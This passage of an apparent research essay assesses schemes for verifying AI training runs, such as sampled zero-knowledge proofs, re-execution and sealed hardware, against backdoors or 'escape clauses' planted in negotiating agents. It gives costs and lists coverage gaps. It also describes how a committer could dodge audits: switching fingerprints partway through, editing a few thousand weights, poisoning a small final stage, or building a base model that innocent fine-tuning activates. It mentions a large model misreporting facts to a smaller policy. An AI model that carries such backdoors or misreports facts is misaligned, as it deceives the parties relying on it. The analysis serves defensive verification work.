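Peigné and colleagues cite the earlier figure as an estimate for training, but it is a rough calculation for running a model. Baker and colleagues started from a prover that took 803 seconds for a Llama model with 13 billion weights. They assumed that this covered one token, and compared it with a chip that generates 668 tokens per second without a proof. Multiplying 803 by 668 gives a ratio of about 536,000. But according to Xia and colleagues, the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens, which reduces the ratio to about 260. That is too low, because the prover was processing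 existing text, which a chip does much faster than generating new text. For fine-tuning steps, Xia and colleagues give a ratio of about a thousand, which would still bring the bill to $100 billion.

The new design is much cheaper mainly because it checks far less of the computation. A typical matrix product in one layer has 33.5 million entries, so checking 4,605 of them reduces the work by a factor of about 7,300. The proof program also takes its results from the trainer's chips and checks them with purpose-built circuits, instead of re-executing the whole training step inside the prover, which saves another factor of about 11. Finally, the auditor challenges only a few of the 100,000 steps. Proving all of them at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the cost of the training, and each proof would still cover only a sample of the entries.

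The $326,000 budget for proofs pays for 10,000 challenges to single operations, 500 to single layers, 100 to chains of six layers, and 10 to full steps. Peigné and colleagues describe this assurance as "detection-grade". If 1% of the steps were false, 1,000 full-step challenges would miss all of them 0.004% of the time. If only one step were false, 1,000 challenges would include it 1% of the time, and the ten in the budget would include it 0.01% of the time. The 1,000 challenges would cost $14 million, which would raise the total overhead to between 16% and 24%.

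A false step could also pass a challenge. The sample will almost certainly expose a change to 1% of the entries in a matrix product, but it has only about a 1.4% chance of catching a change to 100 of the 33.5 million entries. The prover would also have to sample the weights, because by the paper's figures, checking the optimiser's calculation for all 405 billion would take about six times the entire proof budget for a step. That sample could easily miss an edit to a few thousand weights.

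A committer that secretly trains on a poisoned example can also choose where to put the inconsistency. It could publish correct fingerprints for the declared data and the first 50 layers, then switch to fingerprints from the poisoned calculation. Only a challenge that covers the switch would reveal the cheating, so tests that save compute by checking only the inputs would miss it.

These weaknesses matter less for the system's first intended use, enforcing limits on training computation. A trainer who breaks such a limit has to hide a large amount of extra work, and Peigné and colleagues estimate that $15,000–25,000 of proofs would be enough to catch it. An escape clause may be harder to catch because it may need very little extra work.

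### What the design leaves out

The plan covers the pre-training of *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves four common features of frontier training for later.

- Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The sequence of operations therefore isn't fixed in advance, and the trainer would have to fingerprint the router's choices as well. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 both work this way.
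- In reinforcement learning, the proof would also have to cover the random choices behind the model's answers and the grader that scored them. Peigné and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks that a fixed rule can mark.
- When a run spans several data centres, different organisations may control the links between them, so one auditor may not be able to observe them all.
- The auditor's devices can't see traffic between chips inside the same server. The chips' own security features might eventually record it, but current ones lack the necessary interface and speed.

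The size of the test case is still realistic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is only about 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) mentions in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*.

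The share of a current run that the proofs would cover is harder to estimate. Peigné and colleagues call pre-training the largest single block of training computation, but give no percentage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how laboratories allocate their computing resources and having outside evaluators monitor the figures. Such reports could help a counterparty estimate the share. But if the model is a mixture of experts, the current design doesn't cover its pre-training either.

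A training stage's share of the computation is a poor measure of its risk. Lamerton and Roger planted a simple backdoor with fewer than 900 examples, so a committer could easily plant one like it in a final stage that used 1% of the computation. Kaplan also explains that reinforcement learning is where models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and act as assistants. A negotiating agent would probably learn during this stage much of the conduct it promises, and a proof of pre-training wouldn't cover any of it.

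### Verifying a small policy or only the last stage

The states could reduce the cost by committing themselves through a much smaller network. At the same price per operation as the Llama run, training a policy with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens would cost about $15,000, and the counterparty could repeat every step for roughly the same amount. Peigné and colleagues have already made training at this size exactly repeatable on one type of chip.

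A large, unverified model could still read documents and draft proposals, while the small policy made the decisions that the agreement covers. A clause hidden in the large model could take effect only through the information it passed to the small one. For example, the large model might misreport a river level or summarise a dispute misleadingly. The small policy should therefore get the important facts directly from sources such as signed gauge readings. This arrangement would work for sharing water, but it would be much less useful in a negotiation, where judging an offer may require the large model's understanding.

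Another option is to start from an existing base model and verify only its final fine-tuning. If that stage took 1% of the computation, repeating it in full would cost about $1 million for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. But the base model could already contain an escape clause, and fine-tuning might not remove it. Low-rank adaptation, for example, leaves the base weights unchanged. A committer that built the base model might even design it so that innocent-looking fine-tuning data would activate the clause.

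If the committer made the base model, verifying only the last stage gives little assurance. It gives more if the base is a public model, released before the negotiations by a developer with no interest in the river. The two states could list ten such models, fix the fine-tuning data, and then jointly draw one model at random. If one of the ten contained a clause that the committer could use, it would have a 10% chance of being chosen. Fixing the data before the draw would also make it harder to tailor the data to a particular model's weights, as in subliminal learning. Both states would still be exposed to a backdoor planted by the chosen model's developer.

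For a frontier model, the states could combine the two approaches by challenging a sample of the pre-training steps and repeating the final stage in full. Someone would still have to extend the sampling method to mixture-of-experts models, and sampling could still miss a clause planted in a few early steps.

### Comparing the schemes at this scale

The estimates in the table are for a $100 million training run of 100,000 steps on a dense model with 405 billion weights. They use percentages measured on smaller models, which may be optimistic because large clusters spend more time communicating. The MPC figure assumes that an ordinary chip needs less than half a second for the RoBERTa-large training step that took ten minutes in MPC. The estimates exclude buildings, guards and engineers' salaries.

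The schemes give different levels of assurance. Those that check only a sample of steps will usually miss a single false one, the MPC figure assumes that both parties follow the protocol, and sealed hardware fails if someone has broken into the chips.

| Scheme | Total cost (ordinary training = 1) | Largest model shown | Measured or extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint randomness | Barely above 1 | No large run | Extrapolated from the speed of random number generators |
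| Sampled logs | 1.1–1.5 | 7 billion weights | Measured on models with 2 and 7 billion weights, then extrapolated |
| Full re-execution on the same type of chip | 2.0–2.4 | 7 billion weights | Slowdown partly measured; cost of the second run extrapolated |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps | 1.02–1.10, or up to 1.24 with 1,000 full-step challenges | No complete system | Extrapolated, apart from the slowdown for repeatable training |
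| Zero-knowledge proofs of every step with existing provers | Roughly 1,000 or more | 13 billion weights, mostly frozen | Extrapolated from single fine-tuning steps |
| MPC | More than 1,000 | 355 million weights | Extrapolated from one training step |
| Sealed hardware | 1.1–1.25 | About 43 billion weights | Measured on one server with eight chips, then extrapolated |
| Re-execution of a final stage that uses 1% of the computation | About 1.01 | 8 billion weights | Extrapolated |
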